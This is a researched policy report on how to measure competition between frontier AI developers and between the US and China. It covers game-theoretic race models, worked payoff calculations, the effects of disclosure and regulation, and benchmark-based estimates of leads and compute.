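# What to measure about competition between AI developers and states before trying to change it

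## What an AI race is, and why it has to be measured

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI. Officials, commentators and the companies' own staff often describe the competition between these companies, and between the two countries, as a race. Many proposals to slow, verify or regulate frontier AI rest on that description. Their supporters assume that each developer hurries because the others do, and that this leads it to take risks it would otherwise avoid.

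In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a short public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that makes much of this claim. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration that might follow. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing that acceleration deliberately. The signatories include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and senior scientists at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their signatures are good evidence of what insiders believe but weaker evidence that the belief is true, and some of the signatories lead companies whose haste the claim would excuse.

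Surveys of experts have much the same limit. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, and "competitive dynamics" ranked among the five most severe. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6 percent chance of catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths, within five years. But the definition they received already described competition as raising the risk of unsafe releases. They rated how bad that would be, without testing whether competition does raise the risk.

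A formal model cannot settle the matter either. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, competing labs get through this period in 18 months, while labs under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research take 69 months. Gan attributes the difference to the contest for a commercial prize and to each lab bearing only part of the danger its own speed adds. However, Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose the fast pace assumed at the start. The model is therefore useful for working out what follows if labs are in a contest that strong, but data are needed to establish whether they are.

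### Incentives and conduct

A *race* is a situation in which each actor gains from being ahead of the others, so the incentives reward speed. *Racing behaviour* is hurrying because of a rival, whether or not the incentives reward it. A *move* is a dated act that changes an actor's position or pace, such as a release, a pause, a purchase of chips or a new rule. A *reaction* is a change in one actor's conduct caused by another actor's move. *Safety effort* is the time, staff, computing power or delay that an actor spends on reducing the risk of a system. An *intervention* is any attempt to change the competition, such as a disclosure rule, a verified pause, a licence or a treaty.

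People can behave as if they are in a race when their incentives do not form one. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts draws this distinction in a short essay, *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026). Grace imagines chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but they are not in a chess tournament, and any of them who wants to win a prize has a bad strategy. Grace also imagines cities straining to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do the same, with no one sure whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The distinction matters because people use the word "race" to justify moving fast despite great harm to others, and to justify giving up on coordination on the ground that the other side will never stop. Both justifications require the incentives to form a race, and the fact that many people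 are hurrying does not show that they do.

One firm's haste can also mislead observers about the rest of the industry. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at its own steady rate. In one equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm would gain by changing its strategy alone), the leader pauses once it is a certain distance ahead of safety research, while the follower goes at full speed until it catches up. Someone who watched only the follower could conclude that the whole industry was rushing, even though the leader had paused.

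In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI development is not a race because it has no finish line. The Moon landing ended the space race, whereas military and commercial AI will keep improving with no agreed endpoint. This objection alone does not show that there is no race. The definition of a race requires only that actors gain from being ahead, which they can do even in a contest that never ends.

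Their argument about leaks is stronger, because it bears on how long any gain would last. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1. If that is typical, a leader who speeds up also speeds up its rivals. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in advanced chipmaking machines and stealth aircraft have lasted for decades, but attribute them to industrial capacity and tacit know-how. They also address the case that worries the July signatories most, in which AI improves itself and a small lead compounds. They answer that returns to technology usually diminish, and that limits on hardware and electricity would hold the leader back. That is a reasonable assumption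 based on other technologies, but it can't replace measuring how much AI already speeds up its developers' own research.

### Who is competing

The leading American companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, with Meta also building large models. Leading Chinese companies include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and Tencent. The competing states are the United States and China, whose governments control chip exports, spend on infrastructure and regulate the companies.

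A team has to study competition between developers and competition between states separately, since a finding about one may be false of the other. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest American labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. Days later, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) sets out the argument that commonly links the two levels: America must slow down before it builds something it cannot control, it cannot slow down unless China does, China won't, and so America can't. Two of those steps are factual claims about how states behave, and Thompson notes that people who repeat the argument often begin by saying they are no experts on China.

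### Five causes of the same hurry

When two developers bring forward their releases in the same month, or two governments raise spending on chips in the same year, the pattern could have at least five causes, alone or in combination.

One actor may be reacting to the other. For example, Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that China had been building up its chip industry for decades, but that American measures against Huawei and the export controls of 2022 and 2023 led Chinese policymakers to make self-sufficiency a priority along the whole supply chain. The obvious remedy when actors react to each other is for both sides to hold back and verify that the other is doing so. This fails if one actor wants the technology for its own sake and would hurry even without a rival.

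Or both may be responding to a *common shock*, an outside event, such as a new generation of chips, that affects all actors at once and can look like reaction. Reaction and common shocks can be hard to tell apart. For OpenAI's competitors, the release of o1 was both a rival's move and public proof that a method worked. Limiting the supply of a shared input such as chips can dampen a common shock, but it fails against reaction, because rivals who fear each other will hurry with the chips they already own.

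A third possibility is that an actor wants the technology itself. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to work in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can). Spending is consistent with this account. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. But Chan also says Chinese companies are short of chips and capital, so low spending may reflect what they can get rather than what they want. Evidence that a system is dangerous might make an actor want it less, but it doesn't remove the pressure of commercial rivalry, because a company that accepts the evidence still loses customers if it slows down alone.

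Ordinary commercial rivalry can be explained without a theory about AGI or China. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing in September to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that investors' likely response gave them a strong reason to keep going. AI stocks fell in the week after the companies' leaders called for a slowdown. A domestic rule that binds every company would relieve this pressure, but it would not work against rivalry between states, because officials who fear falling behind China will not keep it in force.

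The last cause is a mistaken belief about a rival. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American companies promoted the idea of a race with China while seeking contracts and lighter regulation. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. China's main plan for AI in the economy, known as AI+, does not mention AGI. Transformer discloses that its main funder also backed some of the think tanks in the story. Beliefs about a rival can also become more accurate over time. By November 2026, as jacquesthibs reported in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and the Communist Party's theory journal had warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten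 human survival. Better information corrects a mistaken belief, but it does not address a common shock such as a new chip, which speeds up even developers who understand each other's progress.

### Three kinds of trap

Where competitors do react to each other, the choice of intervention still depends on their incentives. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, rushing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither rushed. Reassurance does not help, because each side would rush even if it were certain that the other would hold back. Only penalties or rewards that change the incentives can stop it. In a *coordination game*, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to be careful if the other is careful and to rush if the other rushes, so most of what they need is reassurance that the other will be careful.

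People often call a coordination game a prisoner's dilemma. Martin, of the Council on Foreign Relations, says the companies seem to see "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which neither will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But if that assurance would be enough to make a company slow down, the company is in a coordination game. The employees' phrase about slowing "unilaterally" fits either game.

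Which game it is may depend on how dangerous the technology is. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models a race between two sides in which whoever builds a superintelligent AI first may lose control of it. When the chance of losing control is low, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, but above some threshold it becomes a coordination game. The worse the disaster is relative to the prize, the lower the threshold. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to come second, because fear of losing gives a side a reason to rush only if its rival is rushing. An important limitation is that the model assumes the chance of losing control is the same whether one side builds or both do, so haste itself adds no danger.

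Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern in a model where the danger grows as capabilities outpace safety research. Rushing is the only equilibrium when risk is low and is no longer an equilibrium when risk is high. At risk levels in between, the same two firms with the same incentives could either rush or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain if the firms can hide new capabilities for a while.

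A *security dilemma* is a different kind of trap, in which steps one state takes to protect itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind and leaves both less secure. Arbel and Tokson think that talk of a race can by itself start one. The response to Amodei's September essay suggests how. Amodei called for a slowdown and also asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips to China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that Beijing dismissed the plan. In the state-run Global Times, Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quoted Chinese experts who thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. A state newspaper is a better guide to what Beijing wants foreigners to hear than to what its officials privately think. Even so, an intervention that combines restraint at home with restrictions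 on a rival clearly risks looking like an attack.

### The measuring tasks, in order

A research team could do the work in the following order. Some steps will overlap, but the results of the early ones show which later steps deserve the most money.

1. Work out which facts would change the choice of intervention. Grace, writing in Time in 2023, named several candidates: how much safety going slower buys, how far one party's safety work protects everyone, whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster, and how others respond.
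2. Measure who is ahead, by how many months, and how fast each actor is moving. If rivals copy every advance within weeks, there is little to gain from being first.
3. Measure what each competitor wants, including what it would want if it had no rivals and how much it would mind a rival's success.
4. Find out what the competitors know about each other, and compare it with what was true at the time.
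5. Record and date their moves, with chip launches and other common shocks in the same record.
6. Test whether one actor's moves cause reactions in another, at company level and at state level.
7. Test whether competition lowers safety effort. Rivals may speed each other up and still test their systems as carefully as before.
8. Decide when there is enough evidence to intervene, counting the cost of waiting. If the July signatories are right about how close automated AI research is, a study that takes three years may come too late to use.

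## Working out which facts would change the choice of intervention

Governments and companies have many ways to intervene in a race. They could publish better evidence of danger and leave each developer to act in its own interest. They could also let outsiders verify what rivals are doing, penalise haste through a licence or a treaty, ration computing power, share the gains so that losing matters less, or pay for safety research. Each works under some conditions and fails under others, so a research team should start with the interventions that someone might really adopt, and work backwards to the quantities that would make one better than another. A quantity is worth measuring only if the best choice of intervention changes within its plausible range.

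The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on how fast they develop AI. Gan used the model of three labs to compare safety requirements with limits on speed. When every lab had to raise the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe fell from 75 to 53.6 percent. A common rule on how much computing power goes to research cut the chance to 4.1 percent. The starting figure of 75 percent comes from a scenario, so these numbers are not forecasts. The comparison does show that the choice between the policies depends on how much of the danger comes from speed itself and how much from neglect of safety at a given speed.

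### A worked example

Suppose two developers are building the same powerful system, and each must choose once whether to be careful or to rush. Each developer values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe win by its rival at 1 − e. Here e is *enmity*, or how much worse a developer considers its rival's safe win than its own. A developer doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers its rival's safe win as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

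In this illustrative example, a developer that wins causes a disaster 10 percent of the time if it was careful and 40 percent of the time if it rushed. If both developers make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one rushes, it wins 90 percent of the time.

If both developers are careful, the outcome is safe 90 percent of the time. Each developer wins half of those times, so each expects 0.45 + 0.45(1 − e), or 0.9 − 0.45e. If both rush, the outcome is safe 60 percent of the time, and each expects 0.6 − 0.3e. If only one rushes, it wins safely with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and its careful rival does so with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The rusher therefore expects 0.54 + 0.09(1 − e), and the careful developer expects 0.09 + 0.54(1 − e).

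| A developer's expected payoff | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 0.9 − 0.45e | 0.63 − 0.54e |
| Rush | 0.63 − 0.09e | 0.6 − 0.3e |

A developer with a careful rival does better by being careful than by rushing as long as enmity (e) is below 0.75, but if the rival rushes, that threshold falls to 0.125. Below 0.125, being careful is therefore better whatever the rival does, and developers who understand the danger need no treaty. Between 0.125 and 0.75, they are in a coordination game, and assurance that the other will be careful can be enough to keep both careful. Above 0.75, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and only a change in the payoffs will stop them from rushing.

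The example also shows roughly how good the assurance has to be. At an enmity of 0.2, a developer should be careful if it sees at least an 8 percent chance that its rival will be careful too. At 0.5 it needs a 50 percent chance, and at 0.7 about 88 percent. A verification scheme that gives enough assurance when enmity is low could therefore be inadequate when it is high.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the same arithmetic shows how large the penalty must be. At an enmity of 0.9, rushing against a careful rival gains a developer 0.054, or about 5 percent of the value of a safe win. An expected penalty slightly above that turns the situation into a coordination game, in which each developer still needs assurance that the other will be careful. The expected penalty has to exceed 0.186 to make care the better choice even against a rival that rushes. If inspectors catch only half of all violations,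 the penalty itself must be twice the expected penalty.

### How much a small lead is worth

The 90 percent figure combines two facts. One is how many months of *lead*, or distance ahead of a rival, a developer gains by rushing. The other is *decisiveness*, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning the whole prize. Varying decisiveness while holding the months fixed moves both boundaries.

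| Lone rusher's chance of winning | Care always pays | Coordination game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | at any enmity up to 1 | never | never |
| 75% | e below 0.5 | e from 0.5 to 1 | never |
| 90% | e below 0.125 | e from 0.125 to 0.75 | e above 0.75 |
| 100% | only if e is 0 | e up to 0.67 | e above 0.67 |

If rivals copy each advance within weeks, a developer that rushes alone still has only about a 50 percent chance of winning, so in this example even developers who detest each other have no reason to rush. If self-improving AI turns a one-month lead into permanent dominance, that chance is close to 100 percent, and assurance works in fewer cases. A team could therefore learn more about whether a treaty needs penalties by studying past leads than by running another survey of how hostile the two sides feel.

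The value placed on disaster matters just as much. The example treats a disaster as no worse than the total victory of a hated rival. If disaster is instead worth −1, with a safe win worth 1, both boundaries double, to 0.25 and 1.5, and the prisoner's dilemma disappears for any enmity up to 1. A team therefore has to estimate the ratio between how bad an actor thinks losing is and how bad it thinks a disaster would be.

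*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) builds a model around this point. Two states each choose between pausing and racing to build superintelligence. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and the harm from a catastrophe can exceed the benefit of winning. If that harm is great enough, both states pause out of self-interest. Unlike the worked example, the model also allows one state to start ahead. In some cases the leader then prefers to pause while the laggard prefers to race. Reassuring the laggard doesn't help in those cases, because it would race even if it knew the leader had paused.

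Some models produce a prisoner's dilemma because of how they treat danger. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Danger doesn't appear in that formula, so slowing down for safety can only make a state less secure. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe that would strike both sides cancels out of each side's decision about whether to move first. The worked example gives a similar result if careful and rushed winners are equally dangerous, since rushing is then the better choice at any enmity above zero. Danger gives a developer a reason to slow down only to the extent that its own haste adds to the danger, which is an empirical question. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma partly on these grounds, arguing that racing raises various risks and makes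 opponents more likely to race.

### What information does

Many proposals would make developers reveal more about their systems. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) showed that this could make a race more dangerous. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins, and its safety level is also its probability of avoiding disaster. As in the worked example, a team's payoff is 1 for a safe win, 1 − e for a rival's safe win and 0 for a disaster.

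The results depend on what the teams know before they choose. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all of them choose the same safety level, μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, capped at 1 for full safety. If everyone knows every team's capability, the strongest team wins, and its safety level is its margin over the runner-up divided by e. If e is 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and so runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. Closer races are therefore more dangerous, but only if the teams know they are close.

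Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2, meaning that capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, but which of the other two cases is riskier can change. With two teams, and both μ and e at 0.5, the risk is 78 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent when every team knows all the teams' capabilities. A larger μ always lowers the risk, because cutting corners then gives a team less of an advantage.

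Ignorance is safest in *Racing to the Precipice*, while secrecy makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because the two models differ in the timing of choices. Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once, so knowing about a rival can tempt them to abandon restraint but can't help them enforce it. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when they see a rival speed up. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it builds a lead that it keeps after the other firm finds out. At medium levels of risk, restraint therefore lasts only if firms detect each other's progress quickly enough. When risk is low, restraint fails even with full openness.

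Before recommending a disclosure rule, a team needs to ask what the rule would disclose. Proof that a rival is keeping to an agreement supports restraint, but news that the rival is two weeks behind may end it. An inspector could report whether a developer has kept to a pause without reporting how capable its systems are. A rule could also require labs to publish the research itself. Gan found that if every lab published its findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace a common rule would set, because none could get ahead. Gan adds that real releases are late and incomplete. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) have also modelled how incomplete information about capabilities affects investment in safety.

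### Safer technology and frustrated laggards

Even safety research could do harm, as the worked example shows. Suppose new research cuts the danger of rushing from 40 to 20 percent and leaves careful development at 10 percent. The boundaries fall from 0.125 and 0.75 to about 0.03 and 0.25. Two developers with an enmity of 0.5, who had been careful because they trusted each other, are now in a prisoner's dilemma. Both rush, and the chance of disaster rises from 10 to 20 percent.

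In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found the same effect, known as risk compensation, in a model of two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The technology is completely safe at the highest of three levels of knowledge. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, but both get −1 if there is a disaster.

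In one of Stafford and colleagues' numerical cases, enmity is 0.3 and one state leads while the other lags. If the most powerful version has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states deploy it immediately. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the laggard can hold back. Above 20 percent, the leader can wait too, and if the laggard catches up, both deploy only the weaker version. Making the technology safer can therefore raise the overall risk, because a state that would have held back may now deploy the most powerful version. Once it is safe enough for both to deploy it anyway, further improvements reduce the risk. Stafford and colleagues looked at the safest equilibrium in each case, so states that fail to coordinate could do worse.

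Whether a close race is more dangerous than an unequal one depends on how hostile and how capable the laggard is. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is not far behind will take the risk, because cutting corners is its best chance of winning, and it becomes more cautious if it catches up. Chip export controls could therefore make the contest safer if they push a rival so far back that it gives up, but they could make it more dangerous if they leave the rival capable, desperate and slightly further behind, especially if they also make it more hostile.

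Lower enmity never increases the risk, either in this model or in *Racing to the Precipice*. Most other changes can help or harm, depending on the circumstances. If a government has to act before it has the measurements, building trust or sharing gains is therefore safer than trying to change how far a rival lags behind.

### When regulation helps and when it harms

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked when a rule against unsafe development would leave developers better off. In their model, a developer earns something at each step of development and wins a large prize for completing a set number of steps. A safe developer pays a cost at each step and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed, s, but may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Developers copy others who are doing well rather than calculating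 their best strategy, so a strategy spreads if it earns more than the alternatives.

When the prize is close and large, unsafe developers win it s times as fast as safe ones but keep it only if they avoid a setback, which has probability p. Universal unsafe development therefore beats universal safe development when s(1 − p) is more than 1, which means when p is below 1 − 1/s. But unsafe development spreads even at higher values of p, up to 1 − 1/(3s), because a lone unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one instead of sharing it.

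If cutting corners makes a developer 50 percent faster, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, developers choose safety without a rule. Between 33 and 78 percent, they cut corners although all would do better if none did, so a rule helps. Below 33 percent, a rule slows development that would have benefited the developers on average. When the prize is distant and earnings along the way matter more than the prize, safe strategies do well over a wider range, and developers can be more cautious than is good for them.

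A team can try to measure how much speed a developer gains by skipping safety work. If the gain is only 10 percent, a rule helps whenever the chance of a setback is between 9 and 70 percent, so a small gain is no reason to think a rule unnecessary. *AI R&D acceleration*, the factor by which using AI speeds up a developer's own progress in AI, also matters because it could shorten the time to reach a distant prize.

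Han and colleagues count only the developers' gains and losses as social welfare. If people outside the industry would also suffer from a disaster, a rule becomes worthwhile at a risk below 33 percent, so their finding that rules can do harm does not carry over to frontier AI without an estimate of that wider damage. They turned to theory because there was "no easy access to data" on the alleged race, according to the journal version, *To Regulate or Not*.

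An experiment has since cast some doubt on the thresholds. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people repeatedly choose between a safe option and an unsafe one that moved them forward 50 percent faster. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent. People chose the unsafe option about equally often at 60 and 90 percent, although these lie on opposite sides of the 78 percent threshold. The experimental game ended at random, however, so its threshold may be different. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had just done so. Falling behind also seemed to encourage it, but that result was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis, and neither pattern was part of the study's original plan. If developers behave like these players, publishing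 better estimates of danger will achieve less than the models imply, and giving developers assurance about their rivals will achieve more.

### What the models leave out, and what to measure

None of the three main models lets a follower learn from a leader's success. If breakthroughs leak, as they did after OpenAI released o1, the models overstate the value of a lead. They also treat each competitor as a single decision-maker, although a government may want restraint while companies under its authority compete for customers. None of them estimates how much one side's spending rises in response to the other's, which the older arms-race equations are meant to do.

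The most serious omission is disagreement about danger. In *Racing to the Precipice* and *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the competitors agree on how dangerous haste is, but real developers do not. A developer that thinks the danger is negligible will rush at a level of enmity at which a more worried rival would still be careful. For many of the quantities below, a team therefore needs both the true value and what each actor believes it to be. An actor's beliefs about danger or decisiveness explain its conduct and how it will respond to an intervention, while the true values determine how much harm that conduct does.

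| Parameter | Observable stand-in | Intervention it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity, compared with the cost of disaster | What leaders give up to stay ahead, and whether they will share technology or join common projects | Assurance if low or moderate, penalties if high; sharing gains to reduce it |
| Decisiveness | How long past leads lasted, and how much revenue or military advantage they brought | Penalties if high; little need for intervention if low |
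| Speed gained by cutting safety effort | Time and computing power spent on tests before release | Minimum testing periods and other common safety rules |
| Danger added by haste | Failures and incidents in hurried releases, compared with slower ones | Publishing evidence of danger; choosing which safety research to fund |
| Size of the lead | Months between comparable systems from different developers | Export controls, or help for a laggard |
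| Delay before a rival notices a breach | Time between internal use of a system and its public release | Inspections and verified pauses |
| Nearness of the prize | AI R&D acceleration and forecasts of automated research | When to bring in a binding rule |
| Number of serious competitors | Developers within a few months of the leader | Whom a treaty or licence must cover; mergers and joint projects |

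## Measuring who is ahead and how fast each is moving

A lead is worth taking risks for only if it lasts long enough to change who wins, so a team needs to measure leads in months. Developers publish test scores instead. To convert a gap in scores into months, the team has to estimate how long AI developers normally take to gain the points that separate the two models.

### From scores to months

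The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130 on this scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. The previous best was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the 5-point gap equaled about 4.3 months of progress.

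Eight days after the release, Epoch reported that a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was roughly level with Fable 5.2. This is consistent with the 4.3-month figure, which is how long the industry would normally have taken to get from 169 to 174. How long Anthropic stays ahead depends on when its rivals release their next models and how good those models are, and OpenAI's was almost ready.

A team should record both the size of a lead and the number of days until a rival closes it. The number of days is a better indication of whether the lead is decisive, because a company can't win many customers in eight days. A company can still gain from a short public lead if its staff used the model in their own research for months before its release.

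The conversion also depends heavily on the rate of progress. The top score in Epoch's data was 154 in November 2025, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and 174 a year later. If the scale has stayed fixed, that is 20 points in a year, and at that rate the same 5-point gap is a lead of only three months. Epoch found that the top score rose almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. In a separate analysis, Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models, but could not determine a precise growth rate. A team should therefore report a lead as a range, calculated from the slowest and fastest plausible rates.

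For a given gap, how soon a follower reaches the leader's present score depends only on the follower's rate of improvement, but how soon it catches up with the leader depends on both rates. Suppose a follower is 5 points behind and gains 20 points a year, while the leader gains 14. The follower will reach the leader's present score in three months, but it will take 5/(20 − 14) of a year, or ten months, to catch up because the leader is also improving. If the leader improves faster than the follower, the follower will never catch up, however small the gap is today.

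The scores are uncertain too. Epoch's range for Gemini 3 Pro was 151.5 to 158.4, a spread equal to about six months of progress at 14 points a year. A four-month lead between two models can therefore be mostly noise.

### How far behind Chinese and open-weight models are

If a follower has caught up with one of the leader's older models, the team can measure the gap from release dates without estimating a growth rate. It finds the date when the leader first had a model at least as good as the follower's, then counts the months until the follower's release. The table shows this gap for five Chinese models, based on Epoch's data. Each was clearly the country's best when it came out.

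| Chinese model | Release | Score | First American model at least as good | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 125.5 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 129.3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, May 2024 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.3 | o1 (full version), December 2024 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 141.7 | o1 (full version), December 2024 | 5.3 |
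| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 145.3 | o3, April 2025 | 3.3 |

All five have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Each was also the best open-weight model in the data at the time, so the table shows the lag of open-weight models too. Among open-weight models, China was ahead. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the best American one in the data, scored 139.6 in August 2025, a level DeepSeek had passed ten weeks earlier.

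The lag seems to fall to about a month in January 2025 and then rise to five months, but much of that movement comes from the method, because frontier scores rise in jumps. OpenAI's best score went from 136.4 in September 2024 to 142.3 in December, and R1's score of 139.3 falls in between. If OpenAI progressed steadily internally over those months, it reached R1's level around the end of October, and the lag was nearly three months.

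Error ranges matter even more. Epoch put the July 2025 Qwen model between 142.0 and 147.8. Its estimated lag behind American models is 1.5 months at the top of that range and 7.2 months at the bottom.

A lag measured on release day also goes out of date. At the end of December 2025, no Chinese model in the data had matched o3, which was more than eight months old. Quoting the 3.3-month lag from July would have made China look much closer than it was. Dividing December's 8.7-point gap by 14 points a year gives 7.5 months, which fits the longer figure. A year later, the best open-weight models are still Chinese and some months behind.

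Even a well-measured lag can understate how far behind a follower is. Companies can tune models to do well on benchmarks, and a developer that trained its model on a stronger model's answers may not be able to make the next advance on its own.

### Who has the computing power

Test scores measure existing models. A developer's computing power better indicates what it can build next and how many AI agents it can run for research.

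Estimates of who has computing power are patchy. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found that about 75 percent of the computing power in their data was in the United States and 15 percent was in China. Their data covered only a small part of the world's AI chips and ended in early 2025. If sales of computing power double every year, half of all the computing power ever sold was sold in the last twelve months, so an estimate this old may be wrong by a lot.

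To make a newer estimate of shares of computing power, a team can multiply chipmakers' sales of each chip by its performance, then divide the total among buyers using company accounts and data centres' electricity use. The team needs to decide whether to measure the computing power located in each country or the computing power that each country's developers use. These differ because a Chinese company, for example, can rent chips in another country.

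Totals can also hide how much computing power a company has left for research. If two companies own equal numbers of chips, but one uses 70 percent of them to serve customers and the other uses 40 percent, the second has twice as much computing power for building its next model. This split is harder for outsiders to see than the total, and it can change within weeks if a company limits its customers' use.

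### What public rankings leave out

A public ranking compares only the models that companies have released. Suppose one developer releases each model a month after finishing it, while another waits six months. If their public models are equally capable, the developer that waits is about five months ahead. A company that keeps its best model for its own research can appear to have fallen behind just when its advantage is growing fastest.

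Including unreleased models can change estimates of a developer's pace as well as its rank. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump when its Mythos model arrived and no lasting change in speed. In Mowshowitz's view, adding the company's internal models rules out that explanation and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

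A team should therefore ask developers when each model finished training and when staff began to use it. An auditor could confirm those dates without publishing a score.

Industry totals can also mislead about pace because a total can speed up when no company in it does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, shows that the revenue of frontier companies (leaving out Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing steadily at three to four times a year and Anthropic at about ten times. The total sped up because Anthropic made up a growing share of it. Similarly, the top score on an index can start to rise faster when a company that improves quickly overtakes one that improves slowly, even though neither has changed its pace.

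### Measuring pace inside a company

The most important question about pace is how much AI already speeds up its developers' own research, because that determines whether a small lead can compound. The figures companies quote often don't measure this speedup.

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day into its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024, but cautioned in *When AI builds itself* that this overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI systems, used the figure to estimate how much AI coding agents had increased a researcher's output. Assuming that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, Kwa found that output had more than doubled in every model tried, though others at METR disagree.

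The answer is sensitive to the assumptions, as a simple version of the calculation shows. If research output depends equally on code and on everything else, and only the amount of code changes, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If code counts for only a third, output doubles. If half the new lines are padding, the increase in useful code is four times rather than eight. And a company whose researchers get twice as much done may still progress less than twice as fast, because their experiments have to wait for computing power.

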